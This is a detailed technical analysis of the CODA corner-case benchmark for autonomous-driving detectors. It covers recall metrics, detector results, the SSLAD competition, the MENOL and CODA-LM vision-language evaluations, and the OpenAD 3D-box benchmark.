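| Cascade R-CNN | BDD100K | 41.4 | 10.4 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| RetinaNet | Waymo | 47.7 | 8.4 | 24.5 | 6.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Waymo | 48.1 | 6.6 | 18.9 | 5.3 |

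All figures are AR in percent.

### The size of the fall

Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M scores 51.6 on ordinary scenes and 8.3 on CODA, a fall of 43.3 percentage points, or 84%. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, the best detector overall, goes from 40.4 to 12.8, a fall of 27.6 points, or 68%.

Li and colleagues describe the drops as "30%-50%", meaning percentage points. Their best detector is the only one of the 18 closed-set detectors to lose less than 30 points, and the largest loss is 44.7 points.

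How many points a detector loses on CODA depends heavily on its score on the original test set. RetinaNet trained on SODA10M scores 11.9 on CODA, only 0.9 points less than the version trained on BDD100K, but it loses 38.8 points because it starts from 50.7. BDD100K's test images are presumably harder, and they have more classes. The CORNER score is therefore more useful than the loss for comparing detectors.

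The two recall figures being subtracted are also calculated differently. Standard average recall is averaged over classes, according to the documentation of the machine-learning library PyTorch, whereas CORNER pools all objects into one class. The RPNs are unaffected because they ignore classes on both tests. The RPN of Faster R-CNN, trained on SODA10M, still drops from 59.7 to 8.1, so the mismatch can't be the main reason for the low scores.

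An AR of 12.8% understates the share of objects the detector boxed, because AR averages recall over overlap thresholds up to 0.95. At the loosest threshold, 0.5, the same detector finds 23.2% of the objects and RetinaNet trained on SODA10M finds 25.2%, so about three quarters still have no matching box. The looser figure seems closer to what matters on the road, since a car that has to brake for a suitcase hardly needs a box that fits to within a few pixels.

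### Classes outside the training labels

The COMMON score splits the drop in accuracy into two parts. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M scores 51.6 on ordinary scenes, 27.2 on CODA's common objects and 8.3 on all corner cases, so it loses 24.4 points in the first step and 18.9 in the second. More than half of the drop therefore occurs on classes the detector learned. For RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, the two losses are 12.9 and 14.7 points.

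This division is rough. CODA's common objects are themselves unusual, such as an overturned truck, so the loss on them comes from both difficult objects and unfamiliar scenery. The remaining loss partly reflects size, since common objects tend to be larger. But novelty matters even among large objects. In Li and colleagues' supplementary results, Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M has a recall of 28.6% on large common objects and 13.7% on large corner cases of all classes.

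A detector can box an object even when it has no class name for it. Cascade R-CNN's CORNER score of 8.3% corresponds to about 490 objects. CODA has fewer than 600 common objects, which would contribute about 160 of these at a recall of 27.2%. The other 330 or so would be novel objects that the detector boxed under a wrong name, roughly 6% of all novel objects. Li and colleagues call novel objects "inherently undetectable" for closed-set detectors, which is true if detection includes giving the right name, but their CORNER score doesn't require that.

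The RPN result suggests that the main problem is finding the objects. An RPN proposes object regions without assigning them classes, yet its recall on CODA is about as low as that of the complete detectors. It learns which areas count as objects from training labels that cover the same short list of classes.

Li and colleagues attribute the lead of the BDD100K detectors to that dataset's longer class list. The average CORNER score over the six designs is 10.4 for BDD100K with ten classes, 8.1 for SODA10M with six, and 7.4 for Waymo with three. This pattern fits their explanation, and Waymo's low score despite its roughly one million images suggests that the number of images isn't decisive. But there are only three datasets, and they differ in many ways besides their labels. CODA also counts traffic signs, buses and motorcycles as novel, although BDD100K labels all three, so part of the BDD100K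 detectors' advantage comes from objects they were trained to detect.

### A different country and a different camera

Detectors usually do worse in unfamiliar places and with unfamiliar cameras, even when detecting ordinary cars. SODA10M's labelled training images cover an unusually narrow range of conditions. Taxi drivers took all 5,000 with phones or dashboard cameras, on city streets in Shanghai on clear days (Han, Liang and colleagues, *SODA10M*, 2021). The validation and test images come from several cities and include rain and night. The ORIGIN score of a SODA10M detector therefore already includes some loss from unfamiliar conditions.

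A change of country can affect the SODA10M detectors on only a minority of CODA, because 74% of the corner cases come from ONCE, which is also Chinese. If the move to Germany and Singapore were the main difficulty, these detectors should do best on ONCE, but they do worst there. This comparison is imperfect, though, because the kinds of objects differ between the parts of CODA.

A cleaner comparison keeps the objects fixed and changes the training data. BDD100K consists of American recordings. On the common objects in the ONCE part, the six designs average 29.6% when trained on BDD100K and 29.1% when trained on SODA10M. Training on American recordings does not seem to lower accuracy on Chinese roads here, although BDD100K is larger and more varied, which may offset a real loss.

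The change of camera is harder to assess. A full SODA10M image has 1920 × 1080 pixels, while a KITTI image has 1242 × 375, less than a quarter as many. To measure the combined effect of place and camera, one could run the same detectors on ordinary scenes from ONCE, KITTI and nuScenes and score them on ordinary cars and pedestrians. Li and colleagues report no such control, so it is unknown how much of the 43.3 points Cascade R-CNN would have lost on these recordings if every object had been familiar.

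### Small objects

COCO's size bands divide objects by their area in the image. As *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists them, small means less than 32 × 32 pixels and large means more than 96 × 96. The best detector's recall on CODA rises steeply with size:

| Detector | Small | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 4.1 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
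| Cascade R-CNN, BDD100K | 3.3 | 6.6 | 17.2 | 10.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | 3.3 | 5.1 | 13.7 | 8.3 |

Li and colleagues don't give the number of objects in each size band, but one can infer the shares from the scores. About 10% of the corner cases must be small, 50% medium and 40% large for the weighted average of the three bands' scores to match the overall score. The same shares reproduce the other detectors' overall scores to within about a tenth of a point.

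If every corner case were large, the best detector would presumably score about 21% instead of 12.8%, recovering 8 of the 27.6 points it lost. Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M would recover 5 of the 43 points it lost. These estimates overstate how much of the loss object size explains, because ordinary test scenes also contain small objects, which lower the ORIGIN score. Large corner cases have an area of at least 96 × 96 pixels, and the best detector of 2022 still missed about four in five of them, as measured by AR.

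### Did the search select objects that detectors miss?

COPG, the pipeline that searched ONCE for corner cases, discarded candidates that a strong private detector had already found, so low scores on CODA may partly result from this filtering. The KITTI and nuScenes scenes did not go through COPG, so scores on the ONCE part can be compared with scores on CODA as a whole to look for this effect.

| Detector | Scoring | All of CODA | ONCE part only |
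|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | CORNER | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | COMMON | 27.5 | 30.1 |
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | NOVEL | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | CORNER | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN, SODA10M | COMMON | 27.2 | 27.2 |

The CORNER scores fit the suspicion. Every detector scores lower on the ONCE part than on CODA as a whole, and because ONCE makes up most of CODA, the table understates the gap between ONCE and the other two parts, KITTI and nuScenes. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has a recall of 12.8% overall and 10.2% on ONCE, which implies about 20% on KITTI and nuScenes together. Object size doesn't explain the gap, since the ONCE part has nearly the same mix of small, medium and large objects. Most of the gap is in medium-sized objects, for which recall is 8.3% on all of CODA but 4.4% on ONCE.

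The COMMON scores support the opposite conclusion. COPG's filter should have affected common objects most, because the private detector had learned to find them. The filter removed any truck or cyclist that the detector recognised from the candidates. The common objects that remain from ONCE should therefore be especially hard, yet 16 of the 19 detectors with a COMMON score do better on them than on CODA's common objects in general. One does equally well and two do slightly worse.

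A likely reason is that people, not COPG, supplied most of the boxes in the selected ONCE scenes, presumably including boxes for some objects that the filter had removed. The search determined which scenes were included but had much less influence on which objects in them were boxed.

This test isn't conclusive either, because there are few common objects. CODA appears to contain just one small common object, because every detector's recall for that category is a multiple of 10%, as happens when a single box passes or fails at each of ten thresholds. The ONCE scenes may also contain more bollards or other objects that are hard to detect for reasons unrelated to COPG.

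Still, the comparison limits how much selection could matter. If selection were the only reason ONCE is harder, removing it would raise RetinaNet's overall score from 12.8% to about 20%, recovering 7 or 8 of the 27.6 points lost. Its true share is probably smaller, given the COMMON scores. Most of the drop would remain even if the test used only the KITTI and nuScenes scenes.

### More boxes, more recall

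RetinaNet's lead over Cascade R-CNN comes at least partly from returning more boxes. Li and colleagues report an average of 86 boxes per image for RetinaNet and 21 for Cascade R-CNN, both trained on SODA10M. Extra boxes can raise AR but never lower it. When each detector is limited to its ten most confident boxes, RetinaNet loses its lead, as its recall drops from 11.9% to 5.4% and Cascade R-CNN's from 8.3% to 5.5%.

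The same ten-box limit also changes which detector scores highest overall. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, which ranked first with 12.8%, falls to 4.8%. The best score with ten boxes is 5.7%, from a version of Cascade R-CNN with a newer image-processing network, trained on SODA10M. With a single box per image, an RPN scores highest, and no detector gets above 0.6%. A very tight limit is unfair in its own way, because the most confident box in a driving scene is nearly always on something ordinary, as it should be.

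Returning more boxes doesn't always improve recall. Li and colleagues note that an RPN returns about 1,000 boxes per image but has lower recall than RetinaNet with 86. They take this as a sign that learning classes helps a detector to recognise objects in general. However, COCO scoring counts only 100 boxes per image by default, according to the *coco evaluation* page of Detectron2, a widely used detection toolbox. If Li and colleagues kept the default, they compared 100 RPN boxes with RetinaNet's 86. That would make RetinaNet's higher recall stronger evidence of the quality of its boxes, but it would also mean that the RPN's other 900 or so boxes were never counted.

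### The case for and against recall

Li and colleagues chose recall over average precision (AP) because CODA's annotations are incomplete. AP would be nearly meaningless here, since training a detector to ignore ordinary traffic could raise its score.

There is also a safety argument, because path-planning software can ignore a doubtful box but can't react to an obstacle that has no box, at least if it depends on the camera detector alone. Li and colleagues justify ignoring class names on the related ground that finding an obstacle comes before identifying it.

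The objection to recall is that it doesn't count false alarms, which can make a car brake for nothing with traffic behind it. Over 1,500 scenes, RetinaNet outputs about 129,000 boxes (86 per image) and Cascade R-CNN about 31,500 (21 per image). At an overlap of 0.5, RetinaNet finds 25.2% of the corner cases and Cascade R-CNN 15.5%, a difference of about 580 objects. RetinaNet therefore outputs roughly 170 additional boxes for each additional object it finds.

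Many of those boxes may be correct detections of ordinary traffic, but not all of them can be. In CODA2022, where annotators also labelled every object of the common classes, CODA's totals give an average of about eight objects per image. If the original scenes are similarly busy, at most one in ten of RetinaNet's boxes could match a labelled object. Most of the others must be duplicates, background, or things that nobody labelled.

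Developers discard boxes below a confidence threshold, and most of the surplus boxes probably have very low confidence, so a car with RetinaNet wouldn't necessarily brake constantly. But the threshold would also discard some of the boxes on corner cases, and Li and colleagues don't report how many would remain. They also don't count false alarms on CODA or discuss unnecessary braking. Their results therefore don't show how many rare objects a vehicle would respond to, or how often it would respond when nothing was there.

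The CODA paper also gives each detector's AP on ordinary scenes, on the grounds that a detector should handle corner cases without losing much precision. Trained on SODA10M, RetinaNet has an AP of 34.0% and Cascade R-CNN 39.4%. RetinaNet's lower AP is a reason for caution about its lead on corner cases, but these figures cover only known classes in ordinary traffic. A detector with few false alarms there could still have many around roadworks.

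Counting false alarms directly requires test images with complete labels. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) uses everyday photographs from COCO, merges all the unknown classes into one and computes AP for it. Its detector, OpenDet, reaches 14.9% on one version of the test, and a standard Faster R-CNN scores zero because it has no "unknown" output. The paper also reports that OpenDet labels some poor boxes on known objects, and some pieces of real background, as unknown, mistakes that recall alone would not penalize.

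Recall and precision do not account for how dangerous a mistake is. On CODA, missing a cone at the kerb lowers recall as much as missing a wheelchair in the lane. Breitenstein (2023), in *What Does Really Count*, argues that evaluation should penalise errors more heavily when they matter more for safe driving, and proposes a weighted overlap measure for models that label pixels.

Recall was probably the right metric for the labels that Li and colleagues had. It would be more informative if reported with a fixed number of boxes and a confidence threshold, neither of which needs new annotations. They partly do this by reporting scores at ten boxes.

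### ORE finds few novel objects

ORE was the only detector in the main comparison with an explicit "unknown" label. Joseph and colleagues built it on Faster R-CNN and changed the training. When the RPN gives a high object score to an area that overlaps no labelled object, ORE uses that area as an example of an unknown object. Training also pushes the features of different classes far apart, with unknowns treated as one more class.

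To decide whether a box holds something unknown, ORE computes an energy from the class scores:

E(f) = −T log Σ exp(g_i(f) / T)

where f stands for the features of the box, g_i(f) is the raw score for class i, and T is a constant called the temperature. The energy is low when at least one class score is high. With T = 1, raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −6.0, while scores of 1, 0 and 0 give about −1.6. Joseph and colleagues fit one curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, using a small set of images with labels for both. ORE then calls a box unknown if its energy is more probable under the second curve.

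On CODA, ORE's CORNER score is 8.3%, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary Faster R-CNN, but its COMMON score is lower, at 18.5% against 23.9%. Its NOVEL score is 3.4%, rising to 7.6% at an overlap of 0.5. Li and colleagues show two images in which ORE handles an unusual cyclist, a cone and a sign, and they write that it can deal successfully with corner cases of both kinds. Their abstract is more accurate in saying that ORE fails to identify novel objects reliably, since it marks only about one in thirty of them.

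The BDD100K detectors have higher NOVEL scores, between 6.5% and 9.7%, although they have no "unknown" label. The comparison is unfair to ORE because a BDD100K detector gets credit for calling a cone a traffic sign and for detecting real traffic signs, which it was trained to find. ORE has to recognise both cones and traffic signs as unknown.

ORE may have had an unfair advantage of its own. In the main text, Li and colleagues say they estimated its energy curves on the SODA10M validation set. In the appendix, they say they used that set and all of CODA, then tested on all of CODA. The appendix's version is more plausible, because the method needs labelled unknowns and SODA10M has labels only for its six classes. If that version is correct, ORE's rule for recognising unknown objects was fitted to the same objects it was tested on, and 3.4% overstates how well it would do on new ones.

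It is also unclear whether this calibration changed the detector. Li and colleagues write that it did not, and that the extra data served only to estimate the curves. But *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* reports that ORE continues to train on the validation images, so the detector can learn from the labelled unknowns. When the paper's experiment prevented this, ORE's precision on known classes fell to 53.96%, compared with 58.45% for Faster R-CNN, and it misclassified many known objects as unknown. Li and colleagues used the released ORE code, and if their run kept the extra training, the detector had learned from CODA before the test.

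ORE's high ORIGIN scores may also be due to how AP was measured. ORE beat the closed-set detectors on ordinary SODA10M scenes, with an AP of 49.2% against 36.7% for Faster R-CNN, which surprised Li and colleagues. Joseph and colleagues measure AP only at an overlap of 0.5, which gives higher figures than the usual average over ten thresholds. If the released code did the same here, the two scores aren't comparable, and ORE may not be more accurate than Faster R-CNN on these scenes.

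ORE's original evaluation, on ordinary photographs, emphasized how many unknown objects a detector mistook for a known class. Joseph and colleagues found that ORE reduced this number from 13,396 to 8,234. A detector can lower the count by returning no box for the unknown objects. CODA's NOVEL score gives no credit for that, which may be one reason ORE's earlier success did not carry over to CODA.

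### Anomaly detection and learning from one example

Li and colleagues compared COPG with two anomaly-detection methods. Both of these methods found more large objects than Faster R-CNN, but the test used only the KITTI part of CODA. They select the abnormal-looking boxes from an RPN's top boxes, so they can't recover an object that the RPN missed.

In the comparison with anomaly detection, Faster R-CNN finds 8.3% of large objects at an overlap of 0.5. Li and colleagues don't say which data they trained it on. The low figure is puzzling because the main results imply that all three versions of Faster R-CNN find between 24% and 31% of the objects outside the ONCE part at the same overlap. Either the nuScenes objects are far easier than the KITTI ones, or the two experiments used different settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that anomaly detection works better.

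Li and colleagues also tried few-shot detection, in which a detector learns a new class from very few examples. They trained two methods, FsDet and DeFRCN, on one labelled example of each of CODA's 34 classes and repeated the experiment five times. DeFRCN did better, with an AR of 6.7% when the class had to be right and 4.5% when it didn't.

The class-agnostic score is lower than the class-wise score even though the task is easier. This is probably because the class-wise score weights every class equally, so a few camper vans count as much as thousands of cones, whereas the class-agnostic score pools all the objects. DeFRCN had a lower class-agnostic score than every closed-set detector in the main results table, none of which was trained on labelled examples from CODA.

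## Later detectors and vision-language models tested on CODA

The best detector Li and colleagues tested in 2022 had an average recall of 12.8% on CODA's corner cases. Later the same year, the top entries in a public competition reached about 80%. The competition used different images, but its scores were probably higher mainly because the teams trained on thousands of images with labelled corner cases. Scores since then are also hard to compare with the 12.8%, because newer systems learn from large collections of web images that already show dogs and strollers.

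### The SSLAD competition

The competition at the SSLAD workshop tested detectors on the test half of CODA2022. Its score is the sum of four figures between 0 and 1:

- AP-common: average precision on the seven common classes, where the class has to be right.
- AP-agnostic: average precision on all annotated objects, ignoring class names.
- AR-agnostic: average recall on all annotated objects, ignoring class names.
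- AR-agnostic-corner: average recall on the corner cases alone, ignoring class names.

Only AR-agnostic-corner resembles the CORNER score of Li and colleagues. Corner cases make up roughly two fifths of the objects in CODA2022, so a detector that finds ordinary traffic well can score fairly high overall while missing many corner cases.

Besides SODA10M and ONCE, the published rules allowed training on ImageNet-1k, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, but they don't mention CODA's own labels. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022*, write that the organisers let everyone use the validation half freely, and all three prize-winning teams trained on it. This gave them 4,884 images from the same sources as the test, with labelled cones, barriers and other novel objects. The test half still had 14 classes that the validation half lacks,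 and SSLAD2022's *ECCV 2022 Workshop SSLAD Track 3* (2022) limited each team to ten submissions on it, which made tuning on the test images difficult.

Zhao and colleagues won with a total score of 3.09. They also submitted a version that used no CODA labels, which scored 2.40. Retraining their best closed-set detector on the validation half raised the total to 3.07, so the labels added about 0.67.

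They don't split the 2.40 into its four parts, one of which, corner-case recall, would be the closest thing to an update of the 12.8%. If the other three figures had been as high as in the winning entry, corner-case recall would have been only 11%. The true value is probably well above that, since AR-agnostic also includes corner cases and could hardly stay at 85% if the detector missed most of them.

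### How pseudo-labels add a class

A pseudo-label is a box that a model has drawn on an unlabelled image and that training then treats as if a person had drawn it. Zhao and colleagues used pseudo-labels to give a detector an output for objects that nobody had labelled. Their version without CODA labels works as follows:

1. Train a closed-set detector on the common classes. Run it on the 10 million unlabelled SODA10M images, train on the resulting boxes, and then fine-tune on the human labels.
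2. Train OpenDet, the open-set detector, on the common classes. It learns compact features for each known class and estimates how likely each box is to hold something unknown.
3. Collect OpenDet's unknown boxes and discard the unreliable ones with the help of ONCE's lidar annotations.
4. Train one detector on the common classes and the remaining unknown boxes together.

After the third step, some cones have boxes instead of counting as background, so the detector learns to respond to them and may also find cones that OpenDet missed. It can't learn about a kind of object that OpenDet never boxes.

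On the validation half, the filtered unknown boxes raised the total from 2.07 to 2.33. Zhao and colleagues then gained 0.13 by renaming every "tram" in the output to "bus", after noticing that SODA10M's trams are the same vehicles as CODA's buses. This renaming raised the total half as much as the search for unknown objects did, which is a reason not to read the total as a measure of corner-case detection.

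Once the winning team had CODA labels, also training its detector on 400,000 images with pseudo-labels for novel objects improved its total score by only 0.02. *SDGDet* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2022), which came third, gained more from pseudo-labels because it started from a weaker detector. It scored 2.63 after fine-tuning on the validation half. Adding pseudo-labelled SODA10M images raised the score to 2.80 and corner-case recall from 71% to 75%.

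The runners-up, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Detect Corner Case with Semi-supervised Learning*, merged all novel classes into one class called "Corner". A large two-stage detector produced the pseudo-labels, and a single-stage detector learned from them, because a detector more like the first would have tended to repeat its mistakes. Their system scored 3.35 on 800 images from the validation half but 3.06 on the test half. The test half's 14 additional classes may account for some of the drop. Another possible cause is that the 800 images closely resembled others the system had trained on.

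Most members of the winning team later published *Loop Mining Large-Scale Unlabeled Data for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2024). It turns the team's method into a loop in which the closed-set and open-set detectors improve each other over several rounds, and a filter removes false detections. The abstract claims a new state of the art on CODA but gives no score.

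### Captions and depth

*Multimodal-Enhanced Objectness Learner for Corner Case Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called MENOL. It also uses pseudo-labels, but its teacher model learns what an object is from captioned photographs.

The method first estimates two extra images from each camera image, without lidar. One shows the distance to each point in the scene, and the other shows which way each surface faces. These images omit colour and texture, but a suitcase on the road still stands out from the flat surface around it, much as a car does. A detector trained on cars is therefore more likely to detect the suitcase.

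The teacher combines an image network with a language network. Xiao and colleagues first train it on about 1.3 million image-text pairs from COCO and two similar collections. For each box, it must identify the words that describe the object, so it can learn from any object a caption mentions, without a fixed class list. They then adapt it to driving with CODA images, their depth and surface pictures, and computer-generated captions. Given the query "all objects", it returns boxes without class names.

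The teacher labels the depth and surface pictures of SODA10M in this way. A second detector, the student, trains on these boxes and on ordinary images with human labels. It sorts objects into the seven common classes and a single novel class for everything else, and it is the only model that runs at test time.

MENOL reaches a corner-case recall of 76.6% on the validation half of CODA2022, using 5,000 labelled images from SODA10M and 100 from CODA. Xiao and colleagues say the test images don't overlap with those 100. Recall falls to 55.7% if the teacher receives only camera images, without the depth and surface pictures. The paper reports no run without the 100 CODA images, or without the student's earlier training on Objects365, a detection dataset with about 1.7 million annotated images. It is therefore unclear how much of the 76.6% comes from MENOL's own design.

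The claimed lead of 71.3 points over ORE, the open-world detector from 2021, is also doubtful. Xiao and colleagues list corner-case recalls of 4.0% for Faster R-CNN and 5.3% for ORE. Li and colleagues published the same figures for the ONCE part of the original CODA, where the detectors had trained on SODA10M alone. The next column also matches (23.3% and 19.2%), although Li and colleagues report it as recall on common objects and Xiao and colleagues as recall on all objects. Xiao and colleagues' table also gives ORE a class-agnostic AP of 37.1%, which is impossible with a class-agnostic recall of 19.2%. They appear to have copied the recall figures from a different test. A better comparison is GOOD, an earlier method that also uses depth and surface pictures and has a recall of 58.5% in the same table.

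| System | Test images | Corner-case AR (%) | Total of four figures | CODA images with labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector of Li and colleagues | Original CODA, 1,500 scenes | 12.8 | – | None |
| SSLAD winner without CODA labels | CODA2022 test half | Not reported | 2.40 | None |
| SSLAD winner | CODA2022 test half | 80 | 3.09 | 4,884 |
| SSLAD second place | CODA2022 test half | 79 | 3.06 | 4,884 |
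| SSLAD third place | CODA2022 test half | 76 | 2.83 | 4,884 |
| MENOL | CODA2022 validation half | 76.6 | 3.02 | 100 |

(The total for MENOL is the sum of its four published figures.)

The later scores cannot be compared directly with the 12.8%, because the test images differ in every case and every system with a published corner-case recall was trained on labelled corner cases. MENOL scores close to the competition entries with far fewer CODA labels, but it used Objects365, which the competition rules did not allow, and its test images lack the 14 additional classes.

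The competition results show that the objects in CODA are not inherently hard to detect, since a detector trained on a few thousand labelled examples can find most of them and draw fairly tight boxes around them. A developer who knows which objects to expect should collect and label examples of them. The results provide much less evidence about how well detectors find objects that nobody thought to label.

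### CODA-LM turns corner cases into questions

Many of the newer results on CODA come from vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. The standard test for them is CODA-LM, the set of questions about CODA2022 images from *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*. Most published scores refer to a test set of just 500 images. There are three tasks:

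- General perception: describe everything on the road that should influence the car, and explain why.
- Regional perception: describe the object inside a red rectangle and explain how it affects the car.
- Driving suggestions: advise the car on what to do.

GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the first draft of the reference answers, and people checked and revised them. When asked for a plain description, GPT-4V tended to overlook small obstacles, so the CODA-LM team had it fill in a form with seven groups of objects, such as vehicles, cones and barriers, before turning the form into prose. For the driving advice, GPT-4V received the image and the revised answers to the first two tasks.

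Another OpenAI model, GPT-4, graded the answers without access to the images. It compared each answer with the reference and gave a score from 1 to 10, which the team multiplied by ten. People then reviewed the grades. On general perception, a model loses points for mentioning anything that is not in the reference, even if it is in the image.

To check the grader, the team took 50 test examples with two model answers each and asked both GPT-4 and people which answer was better. GPT-4 and people agreed in 83.7% of cases on general perception, 85.7% on regional perception and 89.8% on advice. These are 41, 42 and 44 out of 49, so one example seems to be missing. With so few examples, each percentage is uncertain by about ten points either way. GPT-4 is a much better judge than GPT-4V, as the team claims, when GPT-4V sees only the image. When GPT-4V also has the reference answer, it agrees with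 people on just one to three fewer examples per task than GPT-4 does.

| Model | General perception | Regional perception | Driving suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 11.6 | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| InternVL-V1-5-20B | 38.4 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5-8B | 41.1 | 57.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

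MiniGPT-v2 got the lowest possible score, 10, for every piece of advice it gave. GPT-4V leads on general perception and advice. It may have been the best of these models in 2024, but it also drafted the reference answers, and a related model graded the responses.

The team fine-tuned its own model, CODA-VLM, on the CODA-LM images outside the test set. In a trial on 200 test images, fine-tuning raised the underlying model's general perception score from 15.8 to 53.4, and further design changes in the final version added less than 3 points. As in the SSLAD competition, most of the improvement came from training on CODA examples.

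### Scores since 2024

The CODA-LM team ran a competition on these tasks at W-CODA, a 2024 workshop. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ECCV 2024 W-CODA*, report 116 submissions from 56 registered teams, and a winning final score 156% higher than LLaVA-1.5's and 13.4% higher than CODA-VLM's. If the final score is the plain average of the three task scores, the winner scored about 72 out of 100 by either percentage, compared with 64 for CODA-VLM.

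*Towards Safe Mobility* (2026) reports that its model, UniVLT, scores 5.18 for general perception, 7.25 for regional perception and 5.62 for driving suggestions, apparently on the original ten-point scale. Multiplied by ten, all three are lower than CODA-VLM's scores from two years earlier, although UniVLT has the best general perception score in the paper's comparison. A different version of the grader could explain a gap this large, so the lower scores are weak evidence that UniVLT is worse. The paper's comparison covers only open-source models, so it doesn't show how well the commercial successors of GPT-4V would do.

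Regional perception is also weaker for some object groups than the overall score suggests. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026), which proposes ways to improve vision-language models on rare objects, notes that barriers, vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists) and "other" objects appear less often in CODA-LM than the remaining groups. In 2024, GPT-4V scored lowest on vulnerable road users, at 40.6 compared with 56.3 overall.

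### What "novel" means for a web-trained model

Dogs count as novel in CODA because SODA10M has no label for them, but they are very common in the captioned web images used to train some models. COCO, which supplied some of the captions for MENOL's teacher, also has labelled classes for dogs, buses, motorcycles and suitcases.

Learning about dogs from the web is legitimate if the test is meant to measure whether a car can detect a dog. But a high score from a model trained this way is weak evidence of how the car would handle an object that nobody foresaw, because most of CODA's classes are ordinary things that people photograph often.

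Some of the difficulty remains even for these models. The dog in a web photograph usually fills much of the picture, while the dog in a driving image may be small, dark and half hidden behind a parked car. An overturned truck is still an unusual view of a familiar object. CODA also has classes such as "debris" and "misc", which don't correspond to any particular appearance. Xiao and colleagues consider open-vocabulary detectors unsuitable for corner cases for this reason, since such a detector has to match an image region to a name. These detectors also need a list of names to look for. A tester who supplies CODA's class names has already told the detector what is on the road, which nobody can do for a car in traffic. (OpenAD, a later benchmark, tests such detectors with 3D boxes.)

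A web-trained model may also have seen some of the test images, since the KITTI and nuScenes images in the original CODA have been public for years. The published nuScenes labels include cones and barriers, so a detector trained on them has learned from some of the objects that CODA counts as novel. CODA2022 and CODA-LM leave out both datasets, but the remaining sources, SODA10M and ONCE, are also public, and CODA's test labels are now public too.

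CODA-LM is now also used for training. *AppleVLM* (2026) fine-tunes a driving model on it and on DriveLM, a question-answering dataset that includes 4,871 nuScenes frames. This is a sensible use of the data, but CODA's objects are no longer novel to that model. A cleaner test would use new, unpublished recordings with the same kinds of objects. Much worse results on these than on CODA would suggest that the model had memorised some of CODA.

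### What a good answer leaves untested

A model can give good driving advice on CODA-LM without detecting the obstacle, because every image contains some hazard and "slow down and keep your distance" is nearly always reasonable. *Towards Safe Mobility* finds that Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, gives the best advice of the models it compares but is worse than UniVLT at both perception tasks.

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested this problem directly by asking six open-source models driving questions with and without the image, using BDD100K and nuScenes rather than CODA. The models relied heavily on what is usually true of traffic and made confident decisions even without the image. Running CODA-LM without images would take little effort and would show how much of its advice score a model can get by guessing.

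CODA-LM does not test whether a model can locate an object precisely. In the regional task, a red rectangle already marks the object. When the CODA-LM team instead gave the position as coordinates in the prompt, GPT-4V's score dropped from 56.3 to 12.9, close to the minimum. GPT-4V could often describe a marked object, but it could not match four coordinates to a place in the image. The general perception task does require the model to find objects itself, but the model gives their positions in words, and a phrase like "ahead on the left" is too vague for steering around an obstacle.

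The evaluation also doesn't test whether models can judge distance, even though a suitcase 15 metres away calls for immediate braking and one 60 metres away doesn't. The models receive a single camera image, and the grader compares descriptions, so a model can do well without estimating how far away the suitcase is.

The scores also don't measure how long a model takes to answer. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres per second, so if a model takes two seconds to describe a stroller, the car travels about 28 metres before it starts to brake. Among the SSLAD entries, Lu and colleagues run each image through their detectors at five sizes and merge the results, and Xu and colleagues combine three models. Neither team reports how long this takes per image, and a car would probably need a smaller and less accurate version.

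## OpenAD: rare objects with 3D boxes from five driving datasets

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, needs the distance to an object, which a 2D box doesn't show. *OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 2,000 real scenes in which rare objects have both 2D and 3D boxes.

### What a 3D box adds

A 3D box has seven parameters, compared with four for a 2D box, including the object's physical size and heading. A planner can use the size to work out how much of the lane is blocked, and the heading to judge which way a stroller or a truck is likely to move.

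A detector can get any of these wrong even when it has found the object. Distance is the hardest for a camera. An object of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

h = f H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A half-metre suitcase at 15 metres therefore looks as tall as a two-metre object at 60 metres. A detector that recognises a car can estimate its distance from the usual height of cars, but an unfamiliar object has no usual height. A new camera causes trouble for a similar reason. If the focal length halves, everything looks half as tall, and a detector that doesn't correct for this will place it twice as far away. Lidar avoids this problem, though a small or distant object may return too few points to show its size and heading.

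### Who selects and who labels

The scenes come from ONCE, KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse 2, another American driving dataset. Xia and colleagues describe a pipeline that divides the work between people and a vision-language model, which they call a multimodal language model:

1. The model receives an image with the original dataset's boxes drawn on it. It answers whether any object on the drivable road has no box and may affect driving.
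2. People check the flagged scenes and draw 2D boxes around the corner cases.
3. The clustering algorithm that COPG also uses groups the lidar points into candidate 3D boxes. Software matches these to the 2D boxes and people correct them. If no cluster fits, people draw the 3D box themselves with the help of several camera views.
4. The model names the object in each 2D box in at most three words. For each of the five datasets, it also says whether the object belongs to one of the labelled classes. People correct the answers.

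The pipeline starts from images because lidar alone can't detect some of the objects Xia and colleagues wanted, such as cables and nails close to the road surface. They also mention signboards on walls, which is odd because the model is asked only about objects on the road.

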